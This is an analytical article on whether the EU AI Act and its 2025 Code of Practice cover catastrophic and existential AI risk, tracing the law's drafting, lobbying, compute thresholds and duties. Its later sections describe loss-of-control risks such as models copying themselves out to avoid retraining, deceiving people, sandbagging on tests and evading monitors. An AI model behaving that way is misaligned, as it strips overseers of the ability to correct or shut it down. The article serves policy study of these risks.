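# Does the EU AI Act ignore catastrophic and existential AI risk?

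## What the claim says, and how the law changed between 2021 and 2024

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies that offer AI in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. Many of its rules concern particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Critics often claim that it deals only with everyday harms from such uses and ignores the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or end human control.

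The claim has come from quite different sources. In March 2024, days after the European Parliament approved the law, City Journal, which belongs to a free-market American think tank, complained in *Europe Blunders on AI* (2024) that the law "does surprisingly little to address the most catastrophic forms of AI risk". In February 2026 Maxime Fournes, who heads a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of superintelligent AI, told members of the European Parliament that the Act was important but "was not designed to address the existential risk" of a race to superintelligence, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. *Risk without borders*, written for Spain's Elcano Royal Institute between November 2025 and August 2026, examined the Act in more detail, checking it against nine kinds of malicious use. It found that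 the Act does not directly address bioweapons or deliberately created rogue AI, and covers them only through general rules on risk management and incident reporting.

These critics make different claims, and part of the confusion comes from the terms "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", which the Act does not define. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths, from which humanity could still recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. An AI system that permanently took control from humans would be an existential disaster even if it killed nobody.

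The claim has four versions, and the evidence answers each differently:

- The Act contains nothing about catastrophic or existential risk.
- The Act mentions such risks but imposes no duty to deal with them.
- The Act imposes duties, but they are too weak to matter.
- The Act covers catastrophes but not human extinction.

Fournes's remark is closest to the last of these, and the Elcano analysis is closest to the complaint about weak duties. Even City Journal, later in the same article, calls the special scrutiny of the largest models the law's "most reasonable and well-targeted provision", so it does not hold that the Act contains nothing.

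### How the Act sorts AI by risk

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha describes the Act as essentially product-safety legislation, with stricter requirements for higher risks. Article 5 bans some practices outright, including scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases and using AI to read employees' emotions at work (Smuha 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*). The next tier is high-risk systems. Some are components of products already covered by safety law, such as cars and medical devices. Others stand alone and mostly threaten fundamental rights, such as tools that help hire people, detect exam fraud or predict crimes. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and arrange human oversight. The main duty for chatbots and synthetic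 images is disclosure, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or its output. Systems outside these categories face no new requirements.

This scheme depends on what somebody uses a system for, so it is a poor fit for a model that could help a terrorist design a pathogen. Such a model is dangerous because of what it can do, whatever purpose the company sold it for. The final Act covers these models under separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks and which companies can build into many products. Those rules were added late and nearly caused the negotiations to fail.

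### The draft of April 2021

EU advisers discussed very large harms from AI before the Act was drafted. In 2018 the Commission convened 52 experts, about half of them from industry, to write ethics guidelines for AI. The guidelines, published in April 2019, included a list of critical concerns. According to Smuha and Yeung's *The European Union's AI Act*, these included longer-term concerns of the kind now called existential risks. Yeung had been a member of the group and Smuha its coordinator. Thomas Metzinger, an ethics professor, wanted red lines for artificial general intelligence and for AI that people can no longer understand and control, but he got no serious hearing, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. In June 2019 the experts recommended a precautionary approach to AI that poses "unacceptable"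 risks. Smuha and Yeung write that the Commission ignored this advice altogether in its White Paper of February 2020, which was its blueprint for legislation.

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* on 21 April 2021. Officials presented it as a response to the risks of "specific uses of AI", in four levels from minimal to unacceptable. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which, in Smuha's words, "were not part of the regulation's initial draft". The high-risk list included critical infrastructure, so the draft covered at least some AI failures that could kill many people, but it did not address the danger from a very capable model as such. Noam Kolt, a law professor, reached much the same judgement in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, first posted in February 2023. He wrote that the proposal was aimed mainly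 at immediate risks and left a gap on broader, longer-term ones. The claim was therefore fair for the 2021 draft, and even its bluntest version was close to the truth for advanced general-purpose AI.

### General-purpose models enter the text

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, began to fill the gap in 2022. In June 2022 France, which then held the Council's presidency, proposed articles that would apply the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems under some conditions and exempt them under others. OpenAI objected, and sent officials a seven-page white paper that September. Perrigo (2023) obtained the white paper through freedom-of-information requests and published it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

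All four requests in the white paper concern the high-risk tier. OpenAI wanted general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, to stay out of that tier by default. It opposed an amendment, proposed in a European Parliament report, that would have classed text generators as high-risk if a reader could mistake their output for a human's, and suggested relying on the draft's transparency rules instead. It asked for freedom to make safety updates without a new assessment each time. It also wanted minor uses, such as drafting a job description or an exam question for a person to review, excluded from the tier.

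On the first point, the Council's text would have exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI argued that this penalised companies that looked for misuse, since a company that never looked would never have such reasons. It proposed to exempt companies that forbade high-risk uses, checked periodically for possible misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The argument has merit, but the company would have judged its own diligence. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now, who read the paper for Perrigo, summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate".

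The next month, the US government warned that risk-management duties for every general-purpose provider would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because suppliers may not see how customers use their systems. Its paper is quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's launch. The position brought general-purpose AI into the law, but *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) explains that the high-risk rules would not apply to it directly. A later implementing act would specify how they should apply, after a detailed impact assessment. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity then took EU legislators by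 surprise.

Parliament's first reaction was severe. By March 2023 the two members in charge of the file, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, were proposing to classify systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings with lobbyists on AI that month, the most in any month that year by Corporate Europe Observatory's count. But the version Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. It instead created a category of "foundation models", trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Under a new Article 28b, their providers would have to answer for reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. This was the first duty attached to the model rather than to its use. The list still covered mostly familiar risks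 and did not mention mass casualties or loss of control.

### From von der Leyen's speech to the December deal

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen brought extinction into the debate on 13 September 2023, when she read out a warning from hundreds of AI developers and academics in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". She called the AI Act a blueprint for the whole world, urged Parliament and Council to adopt it quickly, and proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate science. She did not ask for changes to the Act in response to the warning.

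The text was moving in the same direction. By October the three institutions, in closed talks, were considering a top tier for "very capable foundation models", whose abilities might go beyond the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". Providers in that tier would face regular outside vetting and independent audits, and would need a strong strategy for reducing risk. Papers obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory show that Microsoft asked for rules on "only the most capable category of models", while Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier. Google likened it to policing the details of how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the car.

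At a negotiating session on 10 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and favoured self-regulation by developers, and Parliament's negotiators walked out. The three governments had industrial reasons. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe, and France and Germany each had a young company to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who represented Mistral in Brussels, had "a key role" in turning the French government against the rules, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. O wrote that the provisions would in effect prohibit European language models from emerging. He also helped start an open letter from 150 European companies, which warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability.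 DigitalEurope, a trade association, feared that the law would regulate startups "out of existence", as ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"* reported. Aleph Alpha wanted the law to regulate applications and not the models themselves.

Parliament and the governments reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) considered it a victory for industry. By its account, the deal dropped most of the duties Parliament had wanted for all such models, such as fundamental-rights checks, and left only transparency rules. Heavier duties remained for models trained with computing power above a set threshold, which only GPT-4 met at the time. Mistral's co-founder, Arthur Mensch, said, "In its final form, the AI Act is perfectly manageable for us."

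The negotiations narrowed the rules to the largest models, which removed protections against ordinary harms such as bias but left duties for exactly the models that people worried about catastrophe have in mind. In Smuha's summary, providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must run evaluations and adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Commission's draft contained no such duties.

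### What the companies asked for and what they got

The lobbying record fits neither the story of a captured law nor that of a law that resisted pressure.

| Request | Who made it | The 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk tier by default | OpenAI, 2022 | Matches: these models have separate rules |
| Regulate applications, not models | Microsoft and Aleph Alpha, 2023 | Does not match: model providers have duties of their own |
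| Cover only the most capable models | Microsoft, October 2023 | Matches in part: the heavier duties apply only to these, lighter ones more widely |
| Reject a special tier for advanced models | Google, October 2023 | Does not match |
| Remove disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2023 | Does not match: providers must publish a summary of training content |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft, 2023 | Matches in the main: the duties that Smuha lists include testing but no independent audit |

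Parliament's June 2023 text also largely met OpenAI's smaller requests. It left out the amendment on human-sounding output and contained an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions, which Leufer told Perrigo "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

A match does not prove that the request caused the outcome. Governments had their own reasons to want light regulation, and Parliament had moved to a tiered approach before Microsoft endorsed one. The companies' access is easier to establish. Corporate Europe Observatory found that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, up to the autumn, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics. The independent audit is probably the most important loss for catastrophic risk, because it would have let someone other than the developer check how dangerous a new model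 was.

### Those who preferred the silence

Not everyone thought the law should deal with extinction. Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that talk of existential risk helped large companies by giving them access to politicians and drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing. The Brussels think tank CEPS made a fuller case in *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress*, published on 16 January 2024, a month after the deal. The piece cited von der Leyen's remark about extinction and added that this risk "thankfully doesn't appear in the AI Act".

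CEPS was criticizing longtermism, the view that influencing the far future for the better should be a priority today. It argued that sound policymaking weighs the costs and benefits of several courses of action and discounts distant effects, partly because they may never happen. Longtermists, it said, in effect set the discount rate at zero, so a single worst case overrides everything else. In its view, this leads them to neglect other threats to humanity, such as climate change and pandemics, which AI might help reduce, and to forget that people want education, work and health as well as survival.

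This objection would be reasonable against a law that dealt only with extinction, but nobody in the negotiations had proposed one. It has less force against rules for disasters that could happen within a few years, because discounting hardly reduces the weight of a harm that close, and a legislator can want to prevent one without caring about the far future. CEPS was right that the word "extinction" does not appear in the Act, but recital 110 of the adopted text does mention loss of control among the risks of the most capable models.

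## What the 2024 law requires of the most capable models

The Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", a term that Recital 110 explains. A recital creates no duty by itself, so whether the law covers catastrophe depends first on its articles, which define systemic risk, determine which models pose it, and set out what providers must do about it.

### The definition of systemic risk

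The European Commission's *Article 3* page, part of its online edition of the Act, has the definition at point 65. A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Point 64 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
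- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

The market is probably mentioned alongside public health because of the Act's legal basis. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explain that the EU adopted the law mainly under its treaty power to harmonise national rules for the internal market.

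The first condition compares a model with the state of the art, but a model doesn't become less dangerous when better ones appear. A model that can help somebody make a nerve agent today will still be able to do so in three years, when it may be far behind the best models. On a strict reading, its capabilities would then no longer be "high-impact".

Article 3 also defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. An unlikely disaster can therefore count as a risk if it is severe enough, though the Act gives no method for weighing probability against severity.

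### Which models the rules cover

The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways a model can come under the stricter rules. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. It also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

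Capabilities are hard to measure, so the law adds a presumption. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or ten million billion billion arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, training takes about six calculations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. With that much text, a model would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

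The rule of thumb covers only the main training run, called pre-training, but the Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data (Recital 111, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run. If the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model used the same share, its total would rise to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

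A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or after learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually learn this one to three weeks before the main training run begins, so the Commission may hear of a model before it exists and can be tested.

The provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It has to prove this, and the Commission decides. If the Commission itself designated the model, the provider can request a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

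The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 on how it interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The guidelines allow a provider to argue that its model no longer matches the most advanced ones. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

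Under the guidelines, providers of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, get no exemption if the model poses systemic risk. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so a person who did so would normally have no duties under these rules, but the original provider has to anticipate such tampering.

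### The four duties

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision on a website about the Act, contains four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", whether these come from the model's development, its release or its use. They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay. And they must keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure, which makes it harder for criminals or hostile states to steal it.

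The second duty matters most here because it requires companies to look for dangers before they cause harm. It mentions development, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking of more than finished products. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release, but *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the Act.

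The reporting duty is narrower. Under point 49 of Article 3, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

All four are harms that have already happened. If a model copied itself to an outside server and engineers deleted the copy before it did any damage, that would not clearly be a serious incident, even though it would be among the most important events to know about for anyone worried about loss of control.

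Article 55 also sets no maximum acceptable level of risk, and it does not expressly require a provider to withhold a model it cannot make safe. It leaves such detail to codes of practice and technical standards. The Code of Practice of July 2025, for example, has its own definition of loss of control. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

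The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What recital 110 adds

Recital 110 describes several of the dangers that people call "existential", "extinction", "catastrophic" or "loss of control" risks, but those words do not appear in it or in Articles 3, 51, 52 or 55. Someone who searched for them could easily conclude that the Act ignores the subject.

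The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, threats to democracy, and the spread of illegal or discriminatory content. It also lists risks that "international approaches" have identified. These include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI system does not do what people want and they struggle to control it, and the possibility that models could copy themselves or train other models. The recital also mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the ways AI could make weapons easier to develop, as well as cyberattacks and interference with critical infrastructure.

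The same list includes bias, disinformation and privacy, with no ranking. Its last item is the risk of a chain reaction whose damage might reach "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The recital describes no larger harm, and this one is far smaller than a global catastrophe, let alone extinction. The phrase suggests that the drafters had regional disasters in mind more than global ones, but it doesn't set a legal limit. It applies only to chain reactions, the recital sets no upper limit on the harm from biological weapons or loss of control, and systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" the examples given.

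A recital cannot add a duty or override an article, but it can help clarify an unclear article. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes the usual methods of legal interpretation: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. Recital 110 is relevant to the last two. If a provider argued that self-replication could never be a systemic risk, the Commission could point to the recital. But it could fine the provider only for failing to assess or mitigate the risk under Article 55, not for breaching the recital.

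The Elcano analysis found that the Act does not directly address bioweapons or rogue AI, which is true of the articles but too strong a claim about the text as a whole.

### Would the definition cover a global catastrophe?

An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would easily meet most of the definition if the risk came from the abilities of the most advanced models. It would harm public health and disrupt the Union market wherever it began. Recital 110 would also make it hard for a provider to argue that it could not have foreseen its model helping someone with biological weapons.

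The value-chain condition is more difficult. If a rogue model escaped from a laboratory, or a thief stole one copy, the harm might never pass through another company's product. A narrow reading of the condition would exclude such cases, but the recital supports a wider one. It covers systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle and includes self-replication, which can happen without any customers being involved.

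The definition covers global catastrophes despite its tie to Europe, because they would also affect the EU. Recital 1 refers to harmful effects "in the Union", and Article 55 to risks "at Union level". An AI-assisted attack on a distant city might therefore fall outside the definition if it barely affected the EU.

The same logic covers human extinction, because extinction would end the Union market. A provider's best counterargument would be that extinction is not "reasonably foreseeable", and experts disagree deeply about that. An AI takeover that killed nobody would be harder to fit under the definition, because it would have to count as harm to fundamental rights or to "society as a whole", and its effect on the market might look positive for a time. Even where the definition covers extinction, it does not require a provider to treat the loss of all future generations as worse than a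 very large disaster.

On the text alone, the first two versions of the claim are wrong. The Act addresses catastrophic risks, and Article 55 imposes duties to deal with them.

Article 2 leaves a large gap by excluding AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers autonomous weapons and military command systems, which could cause a catastrophe. Because of the word "exclusively", a commercial model is not exempt merely because an army also uses it.

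### Is "systemic risk" too vague?

Critics object that a definition this broad leaves too much to the companies. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists four categories of systemic risk that very large platforms must address. The AI Act has a general definition instead, so a provider makes the first judgement about which dangers its own model poses. The definition also has to cover very different kinds of harm. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission's research centre, considers harms such as bias, which become systemic because many people use a model. But the definition also has to cover help with making a pathogen, where one user may be enough to cause systemic harm.

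The argument for an open definition is that a closed list would soon be out of date, and companies could ignore any danger not on it. This argument applies particularly well to catastrophic risk, because nobody can be sure which new ability will prove the most dangerous. But somebody has to make an open definition more precise. In February 2026 the Commission put systemic-risk criteria among its "de-prioritised" items for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). For now, the Code of Practice has to provide most of the precision.

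### The dispute over the compute threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Compute only roughly indicates what a model can do, which in turn only roughly indicates how dangerous it is. The regulation think tank CERRE (2025) objects that a threshold based on a single measure departs from the Act's original technology-neutral approach.

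The link between training compute and capability is also weakening. Erben and colleagues point to models that improve their answers by computing for longer after they receive a question, and the training total does not include that compute. They add that compute predicts average performance across many tasks much better than it predicts performance on any single task. This is a problem for catastrophic risk because helping to build a bioweapon is closer to a single task than to an average of many.

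Still, they conclude that compute is the best measure available before a model's release. Companies can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it without learning trade secrets, and it directs attention to the developers with the most money. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also accepts compute as a useful metric, but warns against using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The Act instead uses a compute threshold to trigger tests and other duties, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

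The Commission can't designate a model it doesn't know about, and the compute threshold works only if companies count their compute honestly. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from November 2026 whose signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check providers' compute claims. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers report two separate estimates, one based on hardware and one on the model's size and data, so that a mismatch would reveal errors or false reports.

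Another worry is that the threshold will soon cover too many models. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), only one model available in the EU had officially crossed it by July 2024, though a few others probably had. By April 2025, about 30 models worldwide had crossed it. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The projection is based on growth in computing power and on how developers had divided it among large and small models.

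Those are not forecasts of how many models the Act will cover, because some will never be available in Europe and providers may win exemptions for others. Kumar and Manning also thought the count might be too low, because companies that modify models could become providers. The Commission's one-third rule, published three months later, makes this much less likely.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. But a single increase would keep the number of covered models small only for a short time. Training compute for frontier models doubles about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and at that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months. Kumar and Manning projected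 a median of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, up from two in April 2025.

A threshold tied to the largest training run would be more stable. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable but reduce safety. Better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, so a rising threshold would stop covering models as capable as those it once caught. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this is a reason to lower the threshold, while limited staff and society's growing ability to defend itself are reasons to raise it. The choice depends on whether the aim is to watch the newest models or to cover every model that can do serious harm. The Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities fits the first aim better, but someone concerned about catastrophe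 would give more weight to the second.

### Where the review stands

The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes that necessary, which it can do without reopening the whole law. In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief national governments on an update that September, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany, which had opposed binding rules for these models in 2023, wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has warned about catastrophic risk, also supported a revision.

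The internal note of February 2026 made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, even though tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as "currently under review". The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments included in the Commission's edition of the Act as of 27 July 2026, left Article 51 unchanged, and the presumption still begins at 10²⁵ FLOP.

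## The July 2025 Code of Practice and the dispute over its contents

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides the detail. Thirteen outside experts led the drafting over about nine months. The Code has three chapters, Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security, and only the last deals with systemic risk.

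The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the Commission's FAQ. Signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) warns that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

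### Who signed

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 21 probably have no model that that chapter covers, since its drafters expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only 5 to 15 providers.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign the Code. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories. Meta's absence became more important in October 2026, when it released its Muse Wonder model and said that it matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding, financial and legal work. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta published no benchmarks to support this. Meta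 does have a safety framework, one of five that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares with the Code, but it has not promised the AI Office that it will take the steps described below.

### How a provider must deal with loss of control

Every signatory with a covered model must assess four risks: loss of control; the model enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents; the model enabling large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

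Appendix 1.4 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, defines loss of control as the danger of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed. This is much more explicit than recital 110 and covers most of what people who fear an AI takeover worry about.

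The definition concerns control of a model, though, and has no minimum scale of harm. It would cover both a model that engineers couldn't shut down for a week and one that nobody ever managed to stop. The chapter comes closest to existential risk in another appendix, which lists damage that may be "permanently irreversible" among the characteristics that help identify a systemic risk.

Suppose a company has trained a model to write software with little supervision. Measures 2.1 to 4.2 of the chapter would require it to do the following about loss of control:

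1. Write scenarios of how control could fail. In one, the model might copy itself to an outside server to avoid retraining.
2. Evaluate the model with methods that are at least state of the art. Testers must look at what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, and include open-ended tests for behaviour that nobody predicted. They must also reduce the chance that the model recognises a test and deliberately does badly.
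3. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".
4. Set measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks a provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but the four mandatory risks must have tiers.
5. Add a safety margin, because tests may miss abilities, the model may improve later and safeguards may fail.
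6. Go ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The last step goes further than Article 55, which has no such express rule. The company must complete the whole process before release and run lighter tests during development, at points it chooses and justifies in advance.

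METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a research group that tests AI models, illustrates what "measurable" can mean with a tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier when it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR stresses that the Code doesn't prescribe this tier. A comparable threshold for loss of control is harder to define because the danger depends on what a model would do unsupervised as well as on its skill.

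### Outside evaluators, reports and incident deadlines

The 2024 Act did not require an independent audit, but the Code partly restores the idea. In addition to running their own tests, signatories must get qualified outside evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company.

A company can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which means that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and raises no materially new danger. The reference can be a model that was on sale before the Code existed, if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The second is when the company searches early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody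 qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is understandable in a young field with few evaluators, but it also lets a dangerous model reach the market without any outside test.

After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days.

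The company must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. In the report, it must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be. It must also include the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version promptly. It must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The company can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report, so this is not a licensing system. It has to publish only summaries, and only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

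Signatories must also report serious incidents quickly. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
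| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The five-day deadline may not close the Act's gap on escapes that harm nobody. The chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so a provider could still argue that it had nothing to report. An event that nearly became a serious incident, which the chapter calls a "near miss", may oblige the provider to update its Model Report but has no reporting deadline of its own.

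### OpenAI's new framework

The Code influenced OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The document covers the Code's four mandatory risks, repeats the Code's definition of loss of control almost word for word, and serves as the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires.

The framework has three tiers for loss of control. In the lowest tier, a model can complete complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow situations after heavy prompting. In the middle tier, a model works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its reasoning. In the highest tier, a model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is escaping human control.

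The Code's effect is easier to see in this document than in OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI wrote the document partly to comply with a California law, and kept its older Preparedness Framework, which it still calls the foundation of its approach. It describes its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", except those for AI that improves itself. The public document has no tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess that risk. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, so either the full version sent to the AI Office contains more, or OpenAI has not yet done everything it agreed to do.

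### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

The Code sets no maximum probability of disaster. Each company chooses its own risk tiers, decides which safeguards each tier needs and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two companies could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test results, and the one in a greater hurry has a reason to be lenient. The drafters had considered performance indicators, but the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left them out and told readers not to expect any in the final version.

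Supporters reply that a company must set acceptable risk levels before release and then keep risks below them, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out. The company must also justify those levels to the AI Office. A common numerical limit would be hard to apply, since nobody can yet calculate the probability of loss of control with any confidence.

That is a good reason not to write a number into the Code in 2025, but it does not explain why the companies should also have the first say on the tiers. A regulator could have set common tiers without knowing any probabilities. The arrangement gives real protection only if the AI Office is able and willing to reject weak justifications.

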